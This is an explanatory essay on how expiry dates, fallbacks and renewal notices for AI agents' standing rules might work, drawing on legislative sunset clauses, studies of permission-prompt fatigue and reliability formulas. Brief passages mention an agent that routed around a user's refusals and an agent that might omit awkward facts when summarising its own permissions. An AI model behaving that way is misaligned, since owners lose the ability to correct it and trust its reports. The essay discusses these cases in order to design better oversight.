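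A useful experiment would give an agent a rule and the reason for it, later let the agent learn that the reason no longer holds, and count how often it follows the rule, ignores it or asks about it. The test should include rules that look outdated but are still good, because otherwise an agent that questioned every rule would score well. Researchers could then repeat the test without giving the reasons. If agents did much better when they knew the reason, owners could help them handle outdated rules just by writing down why they made each rule.

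## How should a rule for an AI agent be renewed, and what applies if nobody answers?

If nobody answers a renewal notice, the agent should do whatever is easiest to undo later. It should hold new invoices until the owner approves them if the notice concerns the permission to pay a supplier, and keep following the rule if it concerns the ban on deleting archived files. The notice also needs careful design, because many people approve an agent's requests without reading them.

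### Four possible fallbacks

BTW Media, a trade publication, argues in an article on internet registries that sunset clauses fail when expiry would cause an outage, because people renew even a weak rule to avoid the disruption. It recommends choosing and testing a fallback before the rule takes effect. Congress never did this for flood insurance, so at each deadline it had to either extend the programme or let house sales stall.

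An owner could choose among four fallbacks:

- Full lapse. The rule ends, nothing replaces it, and the agent relies on its remaining instructions. This suits most memories that software has stored by itself, since losing a guess usually costs little. *Your Agent's Memory Should Expire by Default*, an unsigned essay, proposes giving most new memories a "lease" that ends unless something confirms them. But "don't touch the archive" could be a stored memory too, and a full lapse would remove it.
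- Return to the earlier rule. If the owner raised the payment limit from $200 to $500 last year, it drops back to $200. This works only if somebody kept the old version and it still makes sense. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, adopted a temporary rule on registration data in 2018 because of a new European privacy law. When the rule expired a year later, ICANN used interim arrangements, since some of the earlier practices might have broken that law.
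- A narrower interim rule. The agent keeps paying the supplier, but only invoices under $200 and only to an account it has paid before. The work continues, though a generous interim rule gives the owner little reason to answer. Congress had the same problem with Section 702, because surveillance could continue for nine months after the law lapsed.
- Suspension of new actions only. The agent finishes any payment it has started but begins no others. Past payments stand, and the records stay available.

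*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests a short countdown for actions that the user can easily reverse. The agent announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the user cancels, which applies Madison's idea of tacit assent to one action at a time.

### Why permissions and prohibitions differ

When a permission lapses, the agent normally has to ask before acting. If the lapse was a mistake, the owner soon finds out, because she starts getting questions about invoices. When a prohibition lapses by mistake, the agent has no reason to ask, and the owner may find out only when she looks for a file that the agent has deleted. Jefferson's default therefore suits most permissions, and Madison's suits most prohibitions.

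A single rule can contain both a permission and a limit. "Pay this supplier's invoices under $500 without asking" lets the agent pay small invoices, but it also implies that the agent must ask about larger ones. If the whole rule expires while the agent has access to the bank account, the limit expires too. The fallback should therefore be an explicit instruction to ask before paying this supplier anything.

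Claude Code users can write allow, ask and deny rules. Anthropic says the program enforces these rules, while written instructions only influence what the model tries to do. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, deny rules block actions in every mode. Allow rules have no effect in the mode that skips most permission prompts. Letting an allow rule expire in that mode would change nothing, but letting a deny rule expire would remove a real barrier.

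Even in ordinary use, an agent may no longer prompt the user when a permission expires. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated classifier checks each action in this mode, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. If an allow rule expired, the classifier would presumably decide instead, and the user might never notice. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier can't approve an action that an ask rule covers. Replacing an expired allow rule with an ask rule is therefore safer than deleting it.

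For the office agent's four rules, the fallbacks could be:

| Rule | If it simply disappeared | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier's invoices under $500 | The agent asks, or pays any amount if nothing else limits it | Hold new invoices for approval |
| Never delete anything from the archive | The agent may delete a file for good | Keep the rule and report that its review is overdue |
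| Use British spelling | Spelling may vary | Keep the rule |
| Copy Dana on messages to the bank until the audit ends | Dana may miss messages that the audit needs | Hold her copies until the owner says whether the audit is over |

The agent can send Dana a held copy later, but it can't take back one she has read. But if the audit is urgent, a delay could do more harm than an unnecessary copy.

Holding the supplier's invoices can also cause problems, because an owner who missed the renewal notice while in hospital will miss the questions about invoices too. If the supplier is an office stationer, the result may be a late fee. If it is the phone company, the office could lose its service, so a narrow interim rule that pays the usual monthly amount would be better. A fallback that relies on asking the owner has to be safe even if she doesn't answer for weeks.

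### How often people approve by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, just as a high renewal rate doesn't show that a legislature is. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of that gap must arise because a plan raises a different question, and people often reject one because they want the work done another way. Still, the gap suggests that people will stop and think about some requests.

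Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

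Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own work. The decline during a session is hard to interpret, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly. Even so, if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6 percent, they would still miss most of them.

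Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. Many users respond by turning the prompts off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Some of that increase may be justified trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* attributes longer unsupervised work partly to growing trust and a better product.

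Software practitioners describe both fatigue and trust. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true shares are probably higher.

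This inattention sometimes leads to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. These reports can't show how often approval leads to harm, because they leave out sessions that went well.

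### When people choose to be asked

Yan's experiment is the closest to the office agent's situation because it tested standing rules with people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action separately. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money and deleting things.

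The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked them about an action beyond its task, they approved it 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for the people who decided on each action separately. Overall, the rule-writers' block rate for these actions was about 20 percentage points lower.

It isn't clear why. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test that explanation. The two approval rates are not quite comparable, because the rule-writers saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them. Yan also added some rule-writers later without randomisation, though the first participants, who were randomised, showed a similar gap in blocking. No real money or messages were at risk.

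The rule-writers felt as much in control as everyone else. Of 35 participants, 23 chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every action that involved private information without hindering the task. They couldn't have known when they set the rule that all of those actions would be outside the task. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the person may be busier, even though it feels like a cautious compromise.

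When the supplier rule expires, its fallback is for the agent to ask about each invoice, so 31 invoices produce 31 prompts. An owner who taps "yes" to all of them has in effect renewed the rule by habit. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. The agent should therefore not count approved invoices as a renewal. It could also collect the held invoices into one weekly list, with the unanswered renewal notice at the top.

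### Does a better notice help?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a request matters. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless whoever reviews it knows what the file contains.

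Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues gave each person one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
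| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the relevant facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but after adjustment the data were consistent with anything from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers came from social media, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

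A prompt that takes twice as long to read would be a heavy burden if it appeared 50 times a day, but an extra 17 seconds hardly matters for a yearly notice about a payment permission. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so the agent still needs other limits.

### A renewal procedure

The legal record suggests six steps for renewing a rule that can expire:

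1. Write down the reason when the rule begins, and quote it word for word in the renewal notice. A reader who sees the original reason for the 1979 Iran emergency beside the latest one can tell that the justification has become weaker.

2. Keep a record of how often the agent used the rule, how often the owner overrode it and when it conflicted with another instruction. Counts of FBI searches and court findings of misuse gave Congress specific problems to address in Section 702. Britain's Coronavirus Act required a report every two months on which powers were active, BTW Media notes, so evidence was already available when Parliament voted on renewal.

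3. Send the notice early, with the evidence attached. Australian departments get about 18 months' notice and sometimes still run out of time, but a program can count an agent's payments in seconds. Two weeks may be enough for the office agent, mainly in case its owner is on holiday.

4. Put one rule to the owner at a time, and make it equally easy to keep, narrow, change or end it. Congress kept the Voting Rights Act's old formula, probably because updating it was harder, whereas a Texas sunset bill already contains the proposed changes. Canada's Parliament found it easier to reject two counterterrorism powers because it voted on them alone.

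5. Spread the dates. American presidents and North Rhine-Westphalia have renewed measures in batches, while Texas staggers its reviews so that its staff can investigate each agency. An owner should still review rules together if they depend on the same facts, such as two permissions that involve the same supplier.

6. Limit short extensions. Without a limit, Congress has kept extending flood insurance instead of settling the disputes about it. ICANN's board had to reaffirm its temporary rule every 90 days and could keep it for no more than a year. The office agent's owner might be allowed to postpone her decision once, for a week, before the fallback applies.

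The limit in the last step should cover only postponements. BTW Media wants emergency powers to have a final date after which nobody can renew them, because the people who hold such a power shouldn't be able to make it permanent. But the owner is risking her own money, so she can reasonably keep a good payment rule for 20 years if she looks at the evidence each time she renews it.

If she ends a rule, she also has to make clear how much she is forbidding. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. "Stop paying from the current account" could leave an agent free to use the company credit card. To prevent that, she could say "don't pay this supplier by any method without asking."

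### A notice for the supplier rule

With made-up figures, a completed notice could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Pay this supplier's invoices under $500 without asking." |
| Began | 1 March 2026 |
| Reason given then | "The invoices are small and regular, and the supplier is reliable." |
| Ends | 1 March 2027 (notice sent 15 February) |
| Used | 31 invoices, $9,870 in total. Nine were between $450 and $499. |
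| Overridden | Once. You stopped a duplicate invoice for $210 in September. |
| Possible conflict | Two invoices for the same job arrived on 4 May, for $480 and $475. Together they exceeded the $500 limit. |
| Changes | The supplier changed its bank account on 11 June. The agent has made 19 payments to the new account. |
| Not known | Whether anybody confirmed the new account with the supplier |
| Sources | Bank records and the program's log of the agent's actions |
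| Keep | Same rule for another year |
| Narrow | Lower the limit to $300. You would have had to approve 14 of the 31 invoices yourself. |
| Change | Write new terms, such as a monthly total |
| End | The agent asks before paying this supplier by any method |
| If you don't answer | From 1 March the agent holds new invoices for your approval. Past payments stand. You can postpone once, for seven days. |
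| Decision, 17 February | Narrowed to $300, and only to the new account, which the supplier confirmed by phone today. Ends 1 March 2028. |

The notice contains no recommendation. Hossain and colleagues' best prompt also described what an action would do and left the reader to judge whether it was a violation. A recommendation would save the owner some effort, but she might follow it without reading the rest of the notice.

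The entry under "Not known" may be the most useful one, because it prompted her to phone the supplier. Hossain and colleagues likewise designed their system to report missing evidence as missing instead of treating it as a sign of safety. A notice that listed only what the agent had recorded would have shown 19 successful payments to the new account, which would look reassuring even if a thief owned the account.

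### Who should prepare the review?

Texas has a separate staff check each agency's self-evaluation. If the office agent wrote its own renewal notice, it might truthfully report that it had paid 31 invoices on time and that the owner had overridden only one, but leave out the new bank account and the job that was billed in two invoices. The owner would probably keep the rule after reading that notice.

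An agent could write a summary like that without any motive. Models that summarise long coding sessions often keep the goal and drop the restrictions, and they could leave awkward details out of a review in the same way. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan tested whether agents slant accounts of their own permissions, so the size of the risk is unknown. It is easy to avoid, though, because a program outside the model can take the counts directly from the bank's records.

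Hossain and colleagues' system records each action the agent takes and where the contents of each file came from, and never uses the agent's description of its own work. In a separate test, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. Reviewers who relied on it would therefore get no warning of about one violation in nine, so the owner should also be able to open the underlying records. Such records seem to be in demand, since 57.9 percent of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked wanted a lasting log of what their agents had done.

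The agent can still add useful comments, for example that the duplicate invoice in September came from a billing error the supplier has since fixed. The notice should label these comments as the agent's own, so the owner can read them the way Texas legislators read an agency's self-evaluation.

A second model might check the first one's work, and 39.1 percent of the surveyed practitioners already use another tool or agent for this. The second model should work from the original records, because if it reads only the first model's summary, it can't find what the summary left out.

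Timing can also affect the answer. If the agent chose when to raise a rule, it could do so in the middle of an urgent task, when the owner would be likely to agree. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees often approved requests without much thought because she was "in a rush to deliver something". A program should send the notice on a date that the agent can't change.

In a larger office, the person who answers the renewal notice may not bear the risk. BTW Media argues that staff who operate a measure can supply the facts but shouldn't decide whether to renew it. For example, an accounts clerk who saves an hour a week because the agent pays invoices automatically has a good reason to keep that permission, so whoever is responsible for the money should decide instead.

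### The case against expiry dates

Jefferson wanted laws to expire because repeal was difficult, but the office agent's owner can delete a rule in a minute without persuading a legislature. In the earlier model, cancelling or renewing a rule cost her $20. At the same value of her time, a minute costs about 67 cents, so the default would matter only for rules whose benefit or harm is close to zero.

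Reviewing rules costs much more than deleting them. If she spends five minutes a year on each of 100 rules, the reviews take more than eight hours. If five of the rules are bad, she spends 100 minutes, or about $67 of her time, for each bad one she finds. To save time, she would probably start approving notices without reading them, and that habit could spread to the agent's other requests. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts.

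A date is also a poor guide to when a rule needs attention. The supplier changed its bank account in June, but the notice came the following February, after 19 payments. If the new account had belonged to a thief, the expiry date would have done almost nothing to limit the loss. An agent that asked about the change in June could have prevented all 19 payments. In most years nothing relevant will change before the deadline, so the notice will interrupt her for no benefit. The Ontario stop orders seem a better model because they depended on whether the patient still needed the catheter.

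These objections are decisive for the spelling rule, and they show that not every rule should have an expiry date. They are weaker for rules that could do serious harm, since $67 is a reasonable price for finding a payment permission that could lead to thousands of dollars in losses.

Being able to delete a rule in a minute also helps only if the owner remembers that it exists. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* points out that agents' memory is often invisible to users, who then can't review, edit or revoke what it contains. Even visible rules accumulate. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, and the share of users with such rules was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.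 The figures don't cover how many people later deleted a rule, but easy editing evidently hasn't stopped the growth.

The burden on her attention depends on the number of notices. A few each year, sent when she isn't in the middle of a task, would take much less of it than dozens of prompts a day. Users' willingness to reject plans gives some reason to think they would read an occasional notice about a lasting permission, though none of these studies tested yearly notices.

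Asking when circumstances change is the best of the alternatives, and the owner should use it wherever she can. A program can easily detect a new bank account and hold the next payment until she has checked it. Other changes are harder to detect, and models often fail to detect that a remembered fact is out of date. Some news never reaches the agent, such as a remark over lunch that the supplier is close to bankruptcy. The owner may hear it without thinking of an instruction she gave a year ago, but a renewal notice would remind her that the agent is still paying the supplier without asking.

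## How long should each kind of rule last?

If nothing else limits the damage, the office agent's permission to pay a supplier probably needs a review about once a month, while its ban on deleting archived files shouldn't expire. Both answers come from a formula engineers use to decide how often to inspect equipment. It balances the effort of a review against the harm a bad rule does before anyone notices. Legislatures have usually chosen expiry dates for other reasons.

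### How legislatures chose their dates

| Term | What expires | Main reason for the length |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | A customer's order to an American bank not to pay a cheque | It clears old orders from the bank's records |
| One year | Britain's Armed Forces Act, between full renewals | Both houses must keep consenting |
| Two years | US army funding | Each new Congress has to debate the army again |
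| Five years | Britain's Armed Forces Act, at the latest | Peacetime forces need Parliament's consent |
| Ten years | Most Australian regulations | A shorter term would take more resources |
| Twelve years | Texas agencies | Staff can review about 22 of 134 bodies every two years |

These reasons mostly concern how often somebody ought to consent, or how many reviews the staff can manage. None of them includes a measurement of how quickly the rules go out of date.

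A customer's order telling her bank not to make a payment is the closest legal relative of an agent's standing prohibition, because both restrict what somebody handling her money may do. According to Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, the time limit on these orders clears out those that customers never revoked. New Hampshire law lets customers renew an order in writing for six months at a time, but an oral order lapses after 14 days unless the customer confirms it in writing. The danger of letting an order lapse is reduced because an American bank can refuse to pay a cheque that is more than six months old.

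Parliament renews Britain's Armed Forces Act with a full bill every five years, and in the years between, both houses must approve an order that continues the Act for another year, as the government explained in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025). The Ministry of Defence (2026) traces this back to the 1688 Bill of Rights and the principle that a standing army in peacetime needs Parliament's consent.

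Renewal can run close to the deadline even with five years' notice. The Act was due to expire on 14 December 2026, and on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill*, the Lords still had to consider Commons amendments to the renewal bill.

### A formula for inspecting machines

A hospital's standby generator can fail months before anyone needs it, and nobody will know until somebody tests it or the power goes out. A stale rule is similar, because the agent goes on obeying it without any sign of trouble. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on reliability theory, sets out the standard way to schedule such tests. For a standing rule, the calculation needs three numbers:

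- λ (lambda) is the rate at which good rules go stale. If λ is 0.5 a year, a rule stays good for two years on average and has a 39 percent chance of going stale in its first year.
- L is the yearly cost of obeying a rule after it has gone stale.
- C is the cost of one review.

The formula assumes that a review always reveals whether the rule is stale, and that the owner then fixes or replaces a stale one. Either way, she starts the next period with a good rule. If she reviews it every T years, her yearly cost follows in three steps:

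1. She carries out 1/T reviews a year, which cost her C/T.
2. The chance that the rule goes stale between two reviews is about λT. If it does, it will have been stale for about half the period, or T/2, when she finds out. Her average loss per period is therefore λT × L × T/2, and dividing by T gives a yearly loss of λLT/2.
3. Her total yearly cost is about C/T + λLT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives T = √(2C/(λL)).

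The best interval between reviews grows with the square root of the time each review takes, so a review that takes 100 times as long should happen a tenth as often. This is one good reason for legislatures to wait years between reviews that take thousands of hours. An owner can check a payment rule in minutes, and so can review it more often.

The shortcut works only while λT is small. The exact chance that a rule has gone stale by the next review is 1 − e^(−λT), which never reaches one. Writing x for λT, the best interval satisfies:

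1 − e^(−x)(1 + x) = λC/L

The left side is always below one, so the equation has no solution if C is L/λ or more. Replacing a stale rule with a good one saves L a year until the new one goes stale, which takes 1/λ years on average. A review therefore saves at most L/λ on average, and if it costs more than that, she should leave the rule alone.

### Three of the office agent's rules

The figures below are illustrative, and every input is a guess. A $5 review takes seven and a half minutes of the owner's time at $40 an hour.

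| | Supplier permission | British spelling | Archive ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review (C) | $5 | $5 | $1,005 |
| Rate of going stale (λ) | 0.5 a year | 0.2 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Yearly loss while stale (L) | $2,000 | $20 | $50 |
| Most a review can save (L/λ) | $4,000 | $100 | $500 |
| Interval by the square root | 37 days | 19 months | 20 years |
| Exact interval | 37 days | 21 months | None |

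The yearly loss is the hardest input to guess for the supplier permission, because a stale permission may do no harm for years and then let a thief take thousands of dollars. Munford (1976) handles the same difficulty for fire-fighting equipment in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* by dividing the loss from one emergency by the average time between emergencies. If the owner expects a stale permission to cost her $10,000 once every five years, L is $2,000.

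Reviewing the permission every 37 days would cost her about $99 a year in time and expected losses, compared with about $431 for reviewing it once a year. The yearly notice for this supplier is therefore far too infrequent if it is her only safeguard. But ten notices a year for a single rule would likely lead her to approve them without reading.

She would do better to make the rule safer first. Suppose a program holds payments whenever the supplier's bank account or ownership changes. This catches four out of five relevant changes and reduces λ to 0.1. A monthly cap then limits the loss from the rest to $200 a year. The best interval becomes nearly nine months, and waiting a full year would add less than a dollar to her annual cost. With these safeguards, a yearly notice makes sense.

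The 21 months for British spelling are also misleading, because the formula assumes that only a review can reveal a problem. She reads the agent's messages and would soon notice spelling she no longer wanted. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers failures like this, which become visible after a while. If she notices within a month, a stale spelling rule costs her about 33 cents a year on average. Even the best review schedule would cost $6 a year, so the rule needs no date.

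For the archive ban, the calculation includes a 10 percent chance at each review that a valid rule lapses, perhaps because she doesn't answer, and the agent then deletes something worth $10,000. This raises the expected cost of each review from $5 to $1,005, twice what it could save, so no expiry date is worth setting. The table's figure of 20 years comes from using the shortcut where it doesn't work. The shortcut treats λT as a probability, which can't exceed one, but here λT would be 2.

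Charging $1,005 for every review slightly overstates the risk, because losing the ban does no harm if it is already stale, and it is more likely to be stale as time passes. With this correction, a date about 23 years away would save her around $15 a year, which is too little to be a practical reason for setting one.

She can still review the ban without letting it expire. If the ban stays in force when she doesn't answer, a review again costs about $5, and the best interval between reviews is 18 months. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that she ends a valid ban by mistake, the best interval grows to about two years and eight months.

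### When a review misses the problem

An owner can also make the opposite mistake and keep a stale rule after reviewing it. Kaio and Osaki (1988) studied schedules for inspections that can go wrong in two ways, and *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* derives exact schedules for unreliable tests that also take time. A rough calculation, using the original figures without the extra safeguards, is enough to show how this mistake affects the supplier permission.

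If each review catches a stale permission only half the time, a stale permission lasts for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half of one. The best interval shrinks from 37 days to about 21, and the yearly cost rises from about $100 to $173. If she instead spends twice as long on each review and always catches stale permissions, the best interval is 52 days and the yearly cost is $141.

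Fewer, more careful reviews are the better choice in this example, even before counting fatigue. An engineer can make up for an unreliable test of a machine by repeating it, but repeating reviews may make people less reliable, as seemed to happen to the testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

### How quickly do rules go stale?

No one seems to have published measurements of λ for AI agents' rules. Medical guidelines are a useful comparison because they are standing instructions to doctors, and researchers have tracked when new evidence makes them outdated.

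In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Shekelle and colleagues examined 17 American guidelines by surveying members of the original panels and searching for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and one was unclear. They estimated that 10 percent of the guidelines were outdated after 3.6 years and about half after 5.8 years.

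The recommended three-year review interval was based on the lower end of the range for the 10 percent figure, which was 2.6 years, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. This rule is about how many outdated guidelines doctors should tolerate. It doesn't consider what a review costs or how much harm an outdated guideline does, so a guideline on a deadly drug interaction gets the same three years as one on a minor complaint.

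These guidelines also seem to become outdated faster as they age. If the rate were constant and half were outdated after 5.8 years, a tenth would have been outdated in under 11 months. When the risk of being outdated rises with age, the gaps between reviews should shrink. *Inspection Policies* gives an example in which the first check comes after 206 units of time and the next three gaps are 102, 85 and 75.

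Individual recommendations may age differently from whole guidelines. Of 113 recommendations in four Spanish guidelines, 92 percent were still valid after one year, 81 percent after three and 78 percent after four. Eight percent went out of date in the first year, but about 4 percent of those still valid after three years did so in the fourth. A guideline contains dozens of recommendations, so small changes can add up and make it outdated even if most of its recommendations are still valid. An agent's rules are more like individual recommendations than whole guidelines.

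The Spanish figures average a λ of about 0.06 a year. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 Covid-19 recommendations from NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the English health service. NICE searched for new evidence every week and could update a recommendation at any time. Its rate of updates and withdrawals works out to about 0.56 a year, nine times the Spanish rate. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments.

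The 0.56 figure is only a rough measure of staleness. McFarlane and colleagues counted added hyperlinks and clearer wording as minor updates, and a new evidence review as a major one even if the recommendation didn't change. The rate also varied a lot over time. At a constant 0.56, half the recommendations would have ended within about 15 months, but it took 739 days (about 24 months), and another quarter ended in the next 42 days. NICE probably withdrew or merged many of them at the same time.

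### What a log would have to record

A company that wanted to measure λ for agents' rules would need better records than a list of deletions. For each rule, the log should contain:

- the date it began, its kind, its wording and its reason
- every review, including those that found nothing wrong, and how long each one took
- when the rule stopped being right, as well as when somebody noticed
- how often the agent used it after that date, and what those uses cost
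- whether the owner corrected it, ended it as obsolete, reworded it or lost it by accident
- which model was running

It is often hard to find out when a rule went stale. If the records don't show the date, an analyst can say only that it fell between the last review the rule passed and the one it failed.

To estimate λ, the analyst divides the number of rules that went stale by the total time good rules were in force. If 12 rules went stale over 60 rule-years, λ is about 0.2, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.10 to 0.35, which is precise enough to be useful. An owner with four rules would need 15 years to collect that much data, so the measurements will have to come from companies that can pool many users' records.

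Somebody should also review a random sample of rules. λ will look too high if the log covers only rules that caused trouble, and too low if owners rarely check, because unnoticed stale rules will count as good ones. The log should record accidental losses separately, since they help estimate the 10 percent risk in the archive example. In Texas, sunset bills failed for at least six agencies that the state wanted to keep, or about 1 percent of its 603 reviews. Owners who are ill or on holiday might miss notices much more often than that.

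### If the guesses are wrong by a factor of four

The owner can measure C by timing a few reviews, but λ and L will remain guesses until somebody keeps such logs. The ninefold gap between the Spanish and Covid-19 rates shows how far off a guess could be. Because the formula takes a square root, the best interval changes by a smaller factor than λ or L does. If the true λ or L is four times her guess, the best interval is about half as long as she calculated, and if it is a quarter of her guess, about twice as long.

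| | λ or L is a quarter of the guess | Original guess | λ or L is four times the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier permission | About 75 days | 37 days | 18 or 19 days |
| British spelling | 3.3 years (λ) or 4.1 years (L) | 21 months | 12 months (λ) or 10 months (L) |

An interval that is twice or half the ideal length raises the yearly cost by only about 25 percent, so the owner can round 37 days to a month. But if λ and L are both four times what she guessed, her interval is four times too long and her yearly cost is more than double the minimum.

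Changing the inputs affects the archive ban differently because the ban is near the point where reviewing stops being worthwhile. If L is four times higher, or λ four times lower, L/λ rises to $2,000 and an expiry date can be worthwhile. But the best date would be about 17 years away in the first case and 67 in the second. The conclusion depends more on the chance of an accidental lapse. At $10,000 per accident, the basic formula gives an expiry date only if that chance is below about 5 percent.

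An owner who has no idea what λ is could also plan for the worst case. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution for an unknown probability of failure, a schedule that keeps the worst expected cost as low as possible. This is sensible for rules about money or private data, but it would lead her to review harmless rules too often.

### When a new model should end a rule

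A new model should end a rule only if the reason for the rule depended on the old model. The instruction to write out every step of an addition made up for an early model's mistakes, so a change of model is a better end point for it than a fixed date. Her preference for British spelling and Dana's need to see the bank correspondence don't depend on which model is running.

Permissions are harder to classify. "Pay this supplier without asking" depends partly on the supplier, who hasn't changed, and partly on the agent's record of reading invoices correctly, which belongs to the old model. She could let the permission continue but have the agent ask before making its first few payments under the new model.

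The archive ban should stay in force, but a new model may not follow it as reliably as the old one did, so a change of model is a good time to test the ban on a copy of the archive. If the new model deletes something, renewing the instruction won't help, and the solution is to remove the model's permission to delete files.

Letting every rule expire whenever the model changes would be a mistake. If an owner had 100 rules, spent five minutes reviewing each and changed models three times a year, the reviews would take 25 hours a year. All the notices would also arrive together, while she was still learning how the new model behaved. If only ten of the rules depended on the model and only those expired, the reviews would take two and a half hours a year.

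For rules that work around a model's weakness, a program can do most of the review by giving the new model old tasks without the rule and counting its mistakes. It needs a fair number of tasks, because a model that makes no mistakes in 20 tries could still have a true error rate of nearly 14 percent. With 300 clean tries, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent. Twenty tries may be enough for a rule about layout, but an office that relies on the agent's arithmetic should want 300.

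Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. An owner can't tie a rule's expiry to a change she doesn't know about, so workaround rules also need an ordinary expiry date as a fallback.

### Default lifetimes

Reasonable starting points for an office agent would be:

| Kind of rule | Default lifetime | What should prompt an earlier review |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to spend money or share private data, with alerts and a cap | One year | A relevant change, such as a new bank account |
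| The same permission without those safeguards | One month | The same |
| Ban on something irreversible | No expiry, but a review every two years | Evidence that the ban blocks necessary work |
| Preference whose results the owner sees | No date | The owner corrects the agent's work |
| Rule tied to an event | Until the event, with a backstop a month after its expected date | News that the event has happened or moved |
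| Scheduled report | One year | Nobody has opened the last few reports |
| Workaround for a model's weakness | Until the model changes, and at most one year | A test shows that the model no longer needs it |
| Memory that the software inferred | 14 days unless the owner confirms it | It conflicts with something the owner wrote |

The first four rows follow from the calculations, with some rounding. The others are judgments, and evidence from logs could easily show that they are wrong. The 14-day period comes from the law on oral orders to a bank, because a remark in a chat is a similarly informal way to give a lasting instruction. The software should collect these memories into one short list for the owner to confirm. If it has inferred a ban, it should keep the ban until she answers.

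A rule tied to an event needs more careful wording than the others. The rule about Dana doesn't specify how the agent will find out that the audit is over, and the people involved may disagree about when it ended. If the owner expects the audit to finish on 30 June, she could write: "Copy Dana on messages to the bank until the auditor sends the final report. If you haven't seen the report by 31 July, hold her copies and ask me."

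The event should normally end the rule, and the date matters only if the agent never sees the report. An owner who is unsure of the date should choose an early one. If the audit is still going on 31 July, the owner spends a minute setting a new date and the agent sends Dana the held copies. If the owner had chosen the following January and the audit had ended on time, Dana could have read six months of bank correspondence she no longer needed.
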